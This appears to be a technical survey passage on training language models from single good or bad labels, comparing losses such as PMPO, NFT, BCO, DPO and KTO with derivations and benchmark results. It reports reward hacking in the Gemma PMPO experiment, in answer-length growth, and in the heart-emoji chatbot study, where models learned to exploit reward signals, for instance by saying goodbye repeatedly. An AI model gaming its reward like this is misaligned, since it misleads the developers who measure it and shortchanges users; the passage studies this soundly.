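The exact weight on the KL term is one divided by P(bad), the share of the reference model's responses that are bad. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace it with a constant λ, the KL weight, and combine the two objectives using a mixing weight α:

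L_PMPO = −α (average over good examples of log π_θ) + (1 − α) (average over bad examples of log π_θ) + λ KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

Setting α = 1 uses only good labels, and setting α = 0 uses only bad ones. The KL term in the final formula of the paper's appendix has the wrong sign, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. The formula in the main text is correct.

### How large the KL weight must be

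For a single prompt, minimising the loss means maximising Σ_y c(y) log π_θ(y), where

c(y) = α p+(y) − (1 − α) p−(y) + λ π_ref(y)

If no coefficient is negative, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to c(y). If any coefficient is negative, the objective has no maximum, because it increases without limit as that response's probability approaches zero. The table shows the three-response example with bad labels only (α = 0).

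| λ | Coefficients c | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0, 1.2, −0.2 | None, objective unbounded |
| 5 | 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 |
| 10 | 5, 3, 1 | 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 |
| 20 | 10, 6, 3 | 0.526, 0.316, 0.158 |

At λ = 5, bad labels alone lead to the same policy as good labels alone. A larger λ is safe but leaves some probability on the bad response.

The threshold follows from the coefficient of a response that is always bad. For such a response, p+ is zero and p− is π_ref/P(bad), so

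c(y) = π_ref(y) [λ − (1 − α)/P(bad)]

This is negative unless λ is at least (1 − α)/P(bad). In the example, the threshold is 5 with bad labels only and 2.5 with α = 0.5. At the threshold, the best policy is exactly p+ for any α below 1.

If every response is sometimes good, λ can be smaller. In the running example with α = 0, λ = 2.86 leads to p+, which gives A a probability of 0.615. Lowering λ to 1.71 raises that probability to 0.8, and the objective becomes unbounded only below 1.43. Setting λ too low can therefore make the policy sharper than p+ before it makes training unstable.

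With λ = 0, PMPO raises the likelihood of good examples and lowers that of bad ones. *RIFT* (2026) starts from a similar loss, which multiplies each response's log-likelihood by its reward, positive or negative. It treats the stability of training on negative samples as the core problem.

### The values used in practice

In most of their experiments, Abdolmaleki and colleagues used λ = 2 with only bad labels and λ = 0.5 with both good and bad labels. They usually drew four samples and labelled the best two good and the other two bad, so P(bad) was 0.5. Their printed loss averages the good and bad examples separately, and λ = 0.5 is too small for that loss. They also state a different condition, that λ must exceed 1 − α. This condition is correct if training instead divides the sums over good and bad examples by the total number of samples, because that multiplies the bad term by P(bad).

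| Labels used | λ used | Threshold, separate averages | Threshold, dividing by all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad only | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Good and bad, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Good only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Their test results fit the last column better. They tried five values of λ from 0 to 2 on simulated control tasks. Training on bad labels alone worked well only when λ was above 1, and training on both good and bad labels generally needed λ above 0.5 for the best results. These results don't prove how they computed the averages, because an unbounded objective does not necessarily ruin a short training run.

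Drawing a fixed number of good and bad samples for every prompt also avoids a problem with real logs, where P(bad) varies between prompts. Suppose 5% of responses are bad for one prompt and 80% for another. If training averages the bad examples for each prompt separately, the thresholds with α = 0 are 20 and 1.25. Using λ = 20 for both would be safe, but it would reduce the second prompt's share of bad responses only from 80% to 79%.

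Averaging over all bad examples in the dataset solves this problem, because every bad example then has the same weight and the threshold depends only on the overall share of bad labels. If the two prompts are equally common, that share is 42.5%, and λ = 2.35 leads to p+ on both. Unlike the pointwise classifier, PMPO therefore needs no separate constant for each prompt. This result requires the rated responses to be a fair sample from the reference model. Prompts with more good responses also have more influence on training.

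The threshold also assumes many samples for each prompt. If a log contains one bad response to a prompt, the loss pushes down that response's probability with full weight, while the KL term counteracts this only in proportion to the response's tiny probability under the reference model. A sufficiently flexible model could then reduce the loss without limit at any practical λ, so preventing this depends on shared parameters and a limited number of training steps.

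### Constant weights

Gradient descent on the PMPO loss weights the log-probability gradient of every good example by α and that of every bad example by −(1 − α). These weights stay the same however likely the response becomes, whereas the BCE loss pushes down the probability of a bad response less as the classifier learns to recognise it as bad. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO into positive and negative parts, which share a weight that also shrinks.

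Only the KL term can stop PMPO from pushing down the probability of a bad response. As that probability approaches zero, the KL term pulls up the network's raw score for the response with a force of at most λπ_ref(y). In the three-response example with λ = 4, this maximum is 0.8, which is less than the force of close to 1 with which the bad label pushes the score down. With λ = 10, the pull can reach 2, so the two forces balance while the response still has a probability of 0.11.

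PMPO's loss is also closely related to the paired losses. With β = 1, all three of its terms are averages of implicit rewards, apart from constants:

−α (average of r_θ over good examples) + (1 − α) (average of r_θ over bad examples) − λ (average of r_θ over reference samples)

At α = 0.5, the first two terms match the part of the DPO loss that depends on the labels, −½(r_w − r_l). The rest of the DPO loss grows just fast enough to keep the total above zero, so DPO has no such threshold. In PMPO, λ has to limit the loss instead.

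Abdolmaleki and colleagues also compare PMPO with IPO, the paired loss with a squared error. The parts of the two losses that depend on the labels are the same up to a constant factor. IPO penalises the variance of log(π_ref/π_θ) over reference samples, while PMPO penalises its mean, which is the KL divergence. When the policy is close to the reference model, the mean is half the variance, so the two penalties differ substantially only once the policy has moved far away.

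### Why either label gives the same first step

At the start of training, raising the log-probability of good responses and lowering that of bad ones give gradients in the same direction on average. The average of ∇log π_θ over the model's own responses is zero, so the average over good responses, multiplied by q, and the average over bad ones, multiplied by 1 − q, must cancel. The KL term has no gradient at this point because the policy equals the reference model.

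In the three-response example, good labels alone change the three raw scores in proportion to (0.125, 0.075, −0.2). Bad labels alone change them in proportion to (0.5, 0.3, −0.8), which is the same direction and four times the size. In general, the average step from bad labels is q/(1 − q) times the step from good ones. If only 1% of responses are good (q = 0.01), a failure gives little information about which responses succeed, so the step from bad labels is about a hundredth of the step from good ones, and sampling noise can easily hide it.

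This shared direction is the gradient of log success probability, as *RL2ML* (2026) also explains for tasks with a correct answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) optimises log success probability directly. Its method, MaxRL, therefore has the same objective as PMPO but estimates the gradient from the current policy's samples rather than a reference model's.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares maximising the logarithm of the success probability with standard reinforcement learning, which maximises the success probability. Taking the logarithm multiplies the gradient by one over the success probability. The multiplier is 20 for a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time and 1.25 for one that it solves 80% of the time. The MaxRL gradient is also a weighted sum of the gradients of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with weights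 of 1/k. It therefore includes a contribution from small chances of success that would show up only over many attempts.

MaxRL can also use non-negative scores by maximising the logarithm of their average. In a maze task with such scores, it outperformed GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calls these results initial and leaves broader tests to later work.

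### PMPO on test functions and control tasks

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested PMPO on the Rosenbrock, Sphere and Schwefel functions, which are standard test functions for optimisation methods. In each round, the policy proposed four points, and the best two counted as good. Training on the good points, the bad points or both moved the policy toward the optimum. DPO, trained on the best and worst points, performed about as well as PMPO trained on both good and bad points.

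They then tested simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite on tasks such as making a humanoid stand, walk and run. A separately trained value function ranked four possible actions in each situation. PMPO matched or outperformed MPO, which learns from weighted good outcomes. Training on bad labels alone was enough to learn these tasks, but without the KL term it could quickly make the policy collapse.

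How DPO compared with PMPO depended on how the policy represented actions. DPO worked well when the policy chose among discrete actions, but with continuous actions it needed a very strong restraint (β = 20), learned slowly and reached worse policies. Giving PMPO two samples instead of four made little difference.

Both experiments repeatedly replaced the reference model with the improved policy, which allows many rounds of EM with new samples in each. When the policy stops producing a bad action, the action also disappears from the bad examples, so the constant weight can't keep lowering its probability indefinitely, as it could with a fixed dataset.

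### Stacking blocks from a fixed log

The test most similar to learning from a log of user ratings used a simulated robot arm that had to stack coloured objects, guided by camera images. Each recorded situation had one action with one label, so there were no pairs to compare. The 140,000 recorded episodes came from an earlier reinforcement learning run. A value function trained on all of them labelled the actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad. The policy could also be trained to imitate all 140,000 episodes. This imitation served as the KL term because these episodes stood in for the reference model's output.

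| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Good labels and imitation | 26 |
| Good labels only | 27 |
| Bad labels and imitation | 77 |
| Good labels, bad labels and imitation | 93 |

Plain imitation copied the many failures in the log, and good labels alone covered too few useful actions. Bad labels cancelled the imitation of failures but kept the imitation of other actions, as the derivation predicts.

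Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the dataset to make this effect strong and that it could be smaller in more natural settings. They also report no run that removed the bad actions from the data before imitation. Such a run would have shown whether making bad actions less likely works better than discarding them. The labels came from a value function trained on rewards, so they were probably more consistent than labels from users who each apply their own standard.

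### Gemma and reward hacking

In their language experiment, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 500,000 prompts from real chat conversations. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences ranked them. The top two counted as good and the bottom two as bad.

They computed the KL term token by token. At each position, both models assign probabilities to the whole vocabulary, so they could calculate the divergence there exactly instead of estimating it from the single token the model sampled. The text before each position still comes from a sample. They consider a good estimate of the KL term essential for learning from bad labels and list this requirement as a limitation of the method.

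The reward rose when training used good labels, bad labels or both, and it rose fastest with both. PMPO was competitive with DPO on this measure. GPT-4 also judged the trained model's answers to held-out prompts better than the original Gemma's.

However, partway through training, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 fell for PMPO with both labels. The model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, known as reward hacking. This version did so first because it learned faster from the labels, including their mistakes. The KL term gave limited protection because the researchers periodically updated the reference model, so the term limited how far the model moved in each round of training but not how far it moved in total from the original Gemma.

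Every prompt in this experiment had two good and two bad responses. All of them came from the model in training, and the same reward model scored them consistently, so the experiment doesn't test PMPO on user feedback.

### PMPO in Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 is an agent that learns to play the video game Minecraft from recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a model to predict how the game responds to a player's actions. The agent then practised inside that model, without playing the real game during training.

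A value function predicts the future reward in each imagined situation. An action's advantage is the estimated return after it minus that prediction. PMPO counts an action as good if its advantage is zero or positive and as bad otherwise. It does not use the size of the advantage, so tasks with very different reward scales can contribute equally.

Hafner and colleagues set α = 0.5 and λ = 0.3, and averaged over all good and all bad actions in a batch. They also reversed the KL term to KL(π_θ ‖ π_prior), where π_prior is a frozen copy of the imitation-trained policy. They chose this direction to hold the policy more firmly to reasonable behaviour, because it heavily penalises actions the frozen policy would almost never take.

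Reversing the KL divergence removes the threshold that makes the original PMPO loss safe on fixed data. In the three-response example, eliminating the bad response gives a reversed KL divergence of only 0.223, so the penalty at λ = 0.3 is 0.067. The term for bad examples can still reduce the loss without limit, whatever the value of λ. Dreamer 4 constantly generates new actions from its current policy, so actions the policy no longer produces disappear from the data. Hafner and colleagues found the balance between the three terms very robust in practice, but this may not carry over to a fixed log of ratings.

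Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play, but did so in only 0.7% of 60-minute episodes. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an imitation agent based on Gemma 3. Practice inside the world model helped most on the hardest milestones. The competing agents all learned by imitation, so the results support practicing in the world model but don't show that PMPO works better than another reinforcement learning loss.

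### Negative-aware Fine-Tuning

In mathematics, a program can often check whether an answer is correct, so it is easy to label many model-written answers to each question. Rejection fine-tuning, a simple way to use these labels, trains the model to imitate the correct answers and discards the rest. Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (*NFT*; Chen, Zheng et al., 2025) also learns from the incorrect ones. Its first author, Huayu Chen, had earlier led the work on noise-contrastive alignment.

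NFT splits π_old, the policy that wrote the answers, into p+ and p−, as direct density ratio optimization does with the reference model. NFT estimates q(x) for each question as the share of correct answers, using 16 answers per question in the experiments, while direct density ratio optimization assumes one q for all prompts. NFT skips questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

The model in training, π_θ, should become p+. Putting it into the split and solving for the bad part gives an implicit negative policy:

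π_θ⁻(y|x) = [π_old(y|x) − q(x) π_θ(y|x)] / [1 − q(x)]

NFT trains π_θ to imitate correct answers and π_θ⁻ to imitate incorrect ones. Writing R for π_θ/π_old, the two losses are

- good: −log R
- bad: −log[(1 − q(x)R)/(1 − q(x))]

Raising a wrong answer's probability under the implicit negative policy lowers its probability under π_θ. With q = ½, these losses are those of direct density ratio optimization before its developers changed them for stability.

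Chen and colleagues state that training on incorrect answers alone would also lead to p+, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy. Their proof assumes that the implicit negative policy is a valid distribution, which the loss doesn't ensure. In the three-response example, a policy that always gives the first response has implicit probabilities of −1.5, 1.5 and 1. These sum to one, but the first is negative, so they aren't a valid distribution. The loss on bad examples is still at its minimum, because it depends only on the third response. PMPO with λ = 5 rules out this policy because its KL term also covers the second response. In practice, NFT avoids the problem by training on correct answers too.

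The bad loss can also cause gradient spikes like those in direct density ratio optimization. Here, they occur when a wrong answer's probability rises to nearly 1/q times its old value. Chen and colleagues therefore apply the loss to each token separately and put a lower limit on the ratio inside the logarithm. They found that a limit near zero, which penalizes such rises severely, made the results worse, and they chose a limit of 1.

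The next table shows how strongly three losses push down the probability of a bad response as that probability changes, relative to the initial push. The BCE column uses β = 1 and no offset, and the NFT column uses q = ½ and the chosen limit.

| Probability relative to start | BCE | PMPO | NFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.05 |
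| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.005 |

NFT's push fades even faster than the classifier's, so NFT can work without a KL term. PMPO needs one because its push stays constant.

### NFT and reinforcement learning

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the average reward for a question from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. With good-or-bad rewards, correct answers get a weight of √((1 − q)/q) and incorrect ones a weight of −√(q/(1 − q)), where q is the fraction of the time the model solves the question. These weights are 0.5 and −2 when q is 80%, and 2 and −0.5 when q is 20%.

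Chen and colleagues prove that NFT and GRPO have the same gradient as long as the policy hasn't changed since it generated the answers, provided that NFT multiplies each question's loss by √((1 − q)/q). The gradients differ in later updates on the same answers. Once a token's probability has moved past a limit, GRPO sets that token's gradient to zero, while NFT reduces it gradually.

With α = 0.5 and separate averages for each question, PMPO also weights good and bad answers in the same ratio as GRPO. All three methods therefore start by updating the model in the same direction on any one question, but they differ in how much weight they give each question and in their later updates.

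Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics questions. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

| Training | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | |
| GRPO | 49.5 | |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

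NFT performed about as well as DAPO. The result labelled DPO came from InfoNCA, which can use all 16 answers. Training included an added imitation loss because it was unstable without one.

Training on correct answers alone produced most of the improvement. On the larger model, rejection fine-tuning, which uses only correct answers, achieved 78% of NFT's gain over the starting model. Chen and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the total gain to incorrect answers. That may overstate their contribution, because NFT also gave harder questions more weight, which Chen and colleagues found helpful in itself, while rejection fine-tuning weighted all questions equally.

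Rejection fine-tuning made the models' answers less varied during training, while NFT made them more varied. The added variety may help a model find solutions it rarely produced before. The gap between the methods also widened faster on the larger model, although two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Extensions to images and robots

NFT has had more direct successors than PMPO, mainly for models that produce images or robot movements. These models often start from random noise and remove it in small steps, using a network that predicts the direction of each step, called the velocity. The exact probability of a finished image is difficult to calculate, so a loss based on log-probabilities is hard to use.

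*DiffusionNFT* (2025) applies the good-and-bad split to velocities instead. As *π-StepNFT* (2026) summarises it, the method constructs two velocities from the old one, v_old, and the one in training, v_θ:

- good: v⁺ = (1 − β)v_old + βv_θ
- bad: v⁻ = (1 + β)v_old − βv_θ

In this formula, β controls the distance from the old velocity and is unrelated to the implicit reward. Training fits v⁺ to good samples and v⁻ to bad ones. The average of the two is always v_old, so moving v_θ toward good samples moves v⁻ the opposite way. Velocities can be negative, so NFT's problem with impossible probabilities does not arise. *π-StepNFT* adapts the approach to robots that act on images and instructions.

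The real split is rarely half and half. *DOHF* (2026) shows that the correct share changes during image generation and equals the probability that the current noisy image will lead to a good result. This probability is the counterpart of q(x) in NFT. *DOHF* also derives DiffusionNFT's training objectives as special cases of a more general method for guiding diffusion models.

Bad examples seem to matter more for images than for mathematics. In DiffusionNFT's experiments, training on good samples alone made the image model collapse. In mathematics, rejection fine-tuning, which also trains only on good samples, achieved most of NFT's gain. PMPO also learned from good labels alone in its online tests.

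## Measured comparisons and practical use

Jung and colleagues published BCO in 2025. In their main test of it, they trained four models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B) on three datasets, starting each time with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. A program can't check open-ended conversation as it can a mathematics answer, so GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those in the dataset's test set. The win rates are averages over three random seeds, shown in charts without exact figures.

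### BCO on pairs and on ratings

On UltraFeedback and Capybara, DPO learned from pairs, while BCE, KTO and BCO learned from the same responses labelled one at a time. Plain BCE beat supervised fine-tuning in every case but did worse than DPO. KTO also beat fine-tuning and usually did worse than DPO. With the reward shift, BCO did about as well as DPO in most cases. It scored higher than DPO with the two larger models on UltraFeedback, but the difference was not statistically significant.

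On HelpSteer2, BCO beat DPO with all four models, while KTO beat DPO only with the small ones. But DPO's labels showed which of two answers had the higher helpfulness score, and BCO's showed which answers scored 4. BCO's lead could therefore come from its loss function or from the information in its labels. Training BCO on DPO's pairs, split into good and bad answers, would have separated the two effects, but Jung and colleagues report no such run on HelpSteer2.

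Leaving out prompts whose two answers scored equally keeps the comparison fair, but it also removes an advantage of single-label methods, which can train on those prompts.

### Scores on chat benchmarks

For a second comparison, Jung and colleagues used HelpSteer2 to train two models already trained to follow instructions. The AlpacaEval scores are length-corrected win rates. The Arena-Hard scores are win rates against an older version of GPT-4, with confidence intervals in brackets. The last column shows the average answer length on Arena-Hard, in tokens.

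| Model and training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval wins (%) | Arena-Hard wins (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.86 (24.9–28.9) | 830 |
| DPO | 8.17 | 25.99 | 29.50 (27.2–31.4) | 746 |
| IPO | 8.19 | 30.31 | 20.39 (18.5–22.3) | 432 |
| KTO | 8.24 | 23.42 | 27.81 (26.0–29.9) | 707 |
| NCA | 8.32 | 25.63 | 29.64 (27.3–31.6) | 728 |
| BCO | 8.32 | 28.61 | 31.37 (29.3–33.6) | 762 |
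| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.43 | 31.43 | 47.73 (45.3–50.0) | 776 |
| DPO | 8.40 | 30.95 | 47.82 (45.3–50.3) | 772 |
| IPO | 8.48 | 32.97 | 50.18 (47.6–52.5) | 636 |
| KTO | 8.30 | 28.25 | 47.76 (45.9–50.4) | 775 |
| NCA | 8.45 | 30.24 | 48.98 (46.3–51.3) | 791 |
| BCO | 8.59 | 30.54 | 50.60 (48.5–52.8) | 754 |

BCO has the best or joint-best score on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard for both models, but many of the differences are small. On Llama, its Arena-Hard interval lies above those of the starting model and IPO but overlaps those of DPO, NCA and KTO. On Qwen, it overlaps every other interval, including the starting model's. The MT-Bench gain on Llama, from 8.28 to 8.32, is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.10 between seeds.

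IPO scored higher than BCO on AlpacaEval with both models. On Qwen, only IPO improved on the starting score of 31.43, while BCO lowered it to 30.54. But IPO also made Llama's answers about half as long and lowered its Arena-Hard score by more than six points. AlpacaEval corrects for length, so short answers lose less there, which may explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks.

BCO's answers on Llama were 8% shorter than the starting model's, so longer answers don't explain its gains. Tuning is a bigger concern, because Jung and colleagues varied only the number of passes through the data between methods. The table therefore doesn't show each method's best performance.

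### What labels made from pairs leave out

Jung and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the lack of real-world benchmarks with binary annotations. Most HelpSteer2 prompts come from ChatGPT conversations that users shared, but the scores come from a separate annotation project. Its annotators rated both answers to every prompt, whereas users choose which answers to rate. Splitting a pair also guarantees one good and one bad response to the same prompt. So none of these three datasets tests BCO on a log in which most prompts have one rating and the good and bad labels come from different kinds of prompt.

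Guo and colleagues tested the effect of an extreme imbalance between good and bad labels, a feature of real logs. Removing 99% of the bad responses from Anthropic-HH reduced performance much less than removing 99% of the good ones. At the settings that had worked best on the full data, KTO still won 48.3% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, and their own method, PRO, won 48.9%. Logs of mostly complaints therefore appear harder to learn from than logs of mostly praise, though the remaining labels in this test still came from paired comparisons.

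### Comparisons by other groups

*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* compares BCO, KTO, NCA and DPO. Its main purpose is to test another method, MC-PO, so MC-PO's developers had no obvious reason to favor any of the other four. They tried seven learning rates and averaged the results over three seeds. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, as judged by the language model Mistral-Large. MC-PO did best in five of the six columns.

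| Loss | Mistral-7B, Alpaca | Mistral-7B, Arena | Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B, Arena | Llama Instruct, Alpaca | Llama Instruct, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.1 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 60.3 | 64.2 | 75.9 |
| BCO | 23.0 | 46.7 | 25.0 | 58.2 | 61.2 | 73.5 |
| KTO | 23.0 | 45.8 | 24.5 | 53.4 | 60.4 | 71.2 |
| NCA | 17.3 | 39.9 | 20.5 | 53.4 | 58.0 | 72.4 |

BCO matched or beat KTO in every column, though often by less than a point, and beat NCA by one to seven points. DPO beat BCO by two to nine points in five columns. The exception was Mistral on Arena-Hard, where DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 11.9 across seeds, compared with 1.6 for BCO.

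These results support the claim that BCO improves on KTO, but not the claim that it matches DPO on paired data. The search over learning rates may account for some of the difference from Jung and colleagues' results. The data also differed. For the first two models, the preferred response was the best of seven ranked answers, and the other was picked at random from the bottom five. The instruct model was trained on its own answers.

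The choice of test also affects which kind of loss scores highest. In Guo and colleagues' tests with Mistral-7B, DPO scored 18.4 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above KTO's 17.4 and NCA's 17.2. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, DPO scored 19.2, compared with 25.7 for KTO and 26.4 for NCA. DPO led again on ARC, a set of science questions, with 61.8 compared with 55.4 for KTO and 58.6 for NCA.

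Answers can still grow longer under a pointwise loss. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH with KTO at β = 0.1, the average answer grew from 114 to 236 tokens while the win rate fell. They saw the same pattern with DPO and interpreted it as a sign of reward hacking.

### BCO inside a mixed loss

BCO can also supplement DPO instead of replacing it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained InternVL2, an open model that takes images and text, with a loss that combines three terms:

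L = 0.8 L_DPO + 0.2 L_BCO + 1.0 L_SFT

The last term is the imitation loss on the preferred response, divided by the response's length. The method is called mixed preference optimization (MPO), but it is unrelated to the MPO from which PMPO developed.

The training data contained about three million pairs of responses. For about 2.5 million of them, the model wrote several solutions to a question with a known answer, and each pair combined a correct solution with a wrong one. For the rest, the preferred response was the model's own answer. To make the rejected response, Wang and colleagues cut that answer in half and had the model complete it without seeing the image.

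Extra terms were added to DPO because it had made the model repeat itself. After DPO alone, 16.4% of the answers were repetitive or too garbled to contain a readable result. Adding just the imitation term reduced this to 0.4%, and the full mixture reduced it to 0.3%.

They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model with different combinations of the terms, using data from M3CoT, a set of reasoning questions with images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model answers directly and when it first reasons step by step.

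| Training | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| Imitation | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| BCO | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| DPO and BCO | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| DPO and imitation | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| BCO and imitation | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| All three | 77.7 | 79.1 |

BCO alone beat DPO alone by 5.7 points on step-by-step reasoning and had the highest direct score in the table. Adding imitation raised DPO's step-by-step score by 6.2 points but left BCO's unchanged. BCO and imitation seem to correct the same weakness, which fits the earlier finding that the classification loss, unlike DPO's, penalises a fall in the preferred response's reward. The full mixture's step-by-step score was only 0.7 points higher than BCO's alone, and Wang and colleagues do not report how these scores vary between seeds.

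The weights in the formula are a poor guide to how strongly each term acts. With β = 0.1 and a 300-token preferred response, DPO initially raises that response's log-probability with an effective weight of 0.04, BCO with 0.01 and imitation with 0.0033. If the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses later reach 3 and −3 and δ = 0, DPO's effective weight falls to 0.0002 and BCO's to 0.0009, while imitation's stays at 0.0033. The imitation term therefore matters most once the rewards clearly separate the two responses.

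The mixture's advantage was also narrow on the full dataset. It averaged 66.9 over seven benchmarks scored on a common percentage-like scale, compared with 66.5 for DPO with imitation, 66.1 for BCO with imitation and 61.0 before training. Most of the mixture's lead came from MathVision, a set of math problems with images, where it scored 25.7. BCO with imitation scored 18.8 there, below the starting model's 20.4.

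Other developers have adopted the mixture. *Skywork R1V2*, a 2025 report on a model that reasons about images, uses it to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. *CoRe* (2026) applies it to a model that rewrites queries for video search. Early in that model's training, DPO alone made the preferred outputs less likely along with the rejected ones, and the mixture prevented this. *CoRe* credits BCO with keeping the absolute reward level stable and imitation with anchoring the model, but comparing DPO alone with the full mixture can't show how much each contributes.

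These systems all train on pairs. In the InternVL data with known answers, however, each solution was already correct or wrong before pairing. BCO could also have used questions whose sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, though these would bring back the problem of mismatched prompts.

### Training on real reactions

Real reactions bring difficulties that split pairs don't have. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to answers from Meta's AI chatbot. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. A ten-point increase in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-ups and 7% lower for thumbs-downs.

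A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model was trained with binary cross-entropy to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. The chatbot was not trained with BCO or another direct loss. Ten percent of the reward model's million training examples had hearts. Answers without a heart counted as negative examples, although most users who leave no heart have expressed no opinion. The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give them hearts.

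Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds of a heart by 111, which adds about 4.7 to every logit. This doesn't change how a separate reward model ranks the answers. If a language model served as its own classifier, the reward shift would have to account for the difference.

The reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts from users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been optimised directly for hearts. Han and colleagues then used the reward model, along with others for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

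| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

At a starting rate of 0.1%, these gains amount to about 97 and 280 additional hearts per million answers. Both gains were statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is about 7 to 187.

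The answers became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models also learned to end conversations. Users often leave a heart when saying goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason.

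The version that raised hearts by 28% also lowered the helpfulness score by 16%, which does not fit Han and colleagues' statement that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". They judged that the lower weight gave the better balance.

The experiment shows that a classifier trained on single reactions can change a chatbot in ways that users respond to. It didn't test BCO, KTO or DPO, so it doesn't show how BCO would compare with the other two on the same log. It also still used paired data, since the helpfulness and safety models were both trained on annotators' comparisons.

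### Support in the TRL library

TRL offers BCO in two forms, one of which is an experimental BCO trainer that accepts unpaired examples. In version 1.12 (Hugging Face has since released 1.13), the trainer defaults to β = 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a maximum length of 1,024 tokens for the prompt and response together, so users with long conversations need to raise the limit.

The second form is the "bco_pair" setting in the DPO trainer, which switches the trainer to the BCO loss, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. It needs a preferred and a dispreferred response for each prompt, so it doesn't suit a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on single responses. *dpo trainer*, a guide to the same trainer, shows how to combine the losses using InternVL's weights of 0.8 for DPO, 0.2 for BCO and 1.0 for imitation.

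### What each method needs

The next table compares the data and computation the main methods require. The number of responses is the minimum each loss needs.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Labels | Models and extra computation | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | Which is better | Reference model | β |
| BCO | 1 | Good and bad | Reference model | β, averaging rate ρ |
| BCO with matching | 1 | Good and bad | Reference model, prompt embeddings, prompt classifier | β, ρ, limits on density ratio |
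| KTO | 1 | Good and bad | Reference model, extra pass for z_ref | β, λ_D, λ_U |
| DRO | 1 | Scores or good and bad | Reference model, learned V(x) | β |
| RDRO | 1 | Good and bad | Reference model | Share of good responses q |
| NCA and InfoNCA | 2 | Scores or which is better | Reference model | β, τ |
| PMPO | 1 | Good, bad or both | Reference model, KL estimate | α, λ |
| NFT | Several | Correct and incorrect | Model that wrote the answers | Limit on the ratio |

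A method that accepts one response per prompt may still need many prompts. BCO used 14,442 labels from HelpSteer2. If users rate 0.6% of answers, as they did with Google's coding assistant, collecting that many labels takes about 2.4 million answers. The source of the responses can also matter. RDRO and PMPO derive their targets by assuming that the reference model wrote the responses, so those targets can be wrong for logs from an older or different model. BCO's loss doesn't require this assumption, but it still depends on which answers users chose to rate.

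Most of these methods need the reference model only for the probabilities of logged responses. A developer can compute these once, store them and remove the reference model from memory. TRL's BCO trainer supports this. Storing the probabilities is harder with the exact token-by-token KL term used with PMPO, which needs the probability of every possible token at every position. For a 200-token response and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, that is 50 million numbers.

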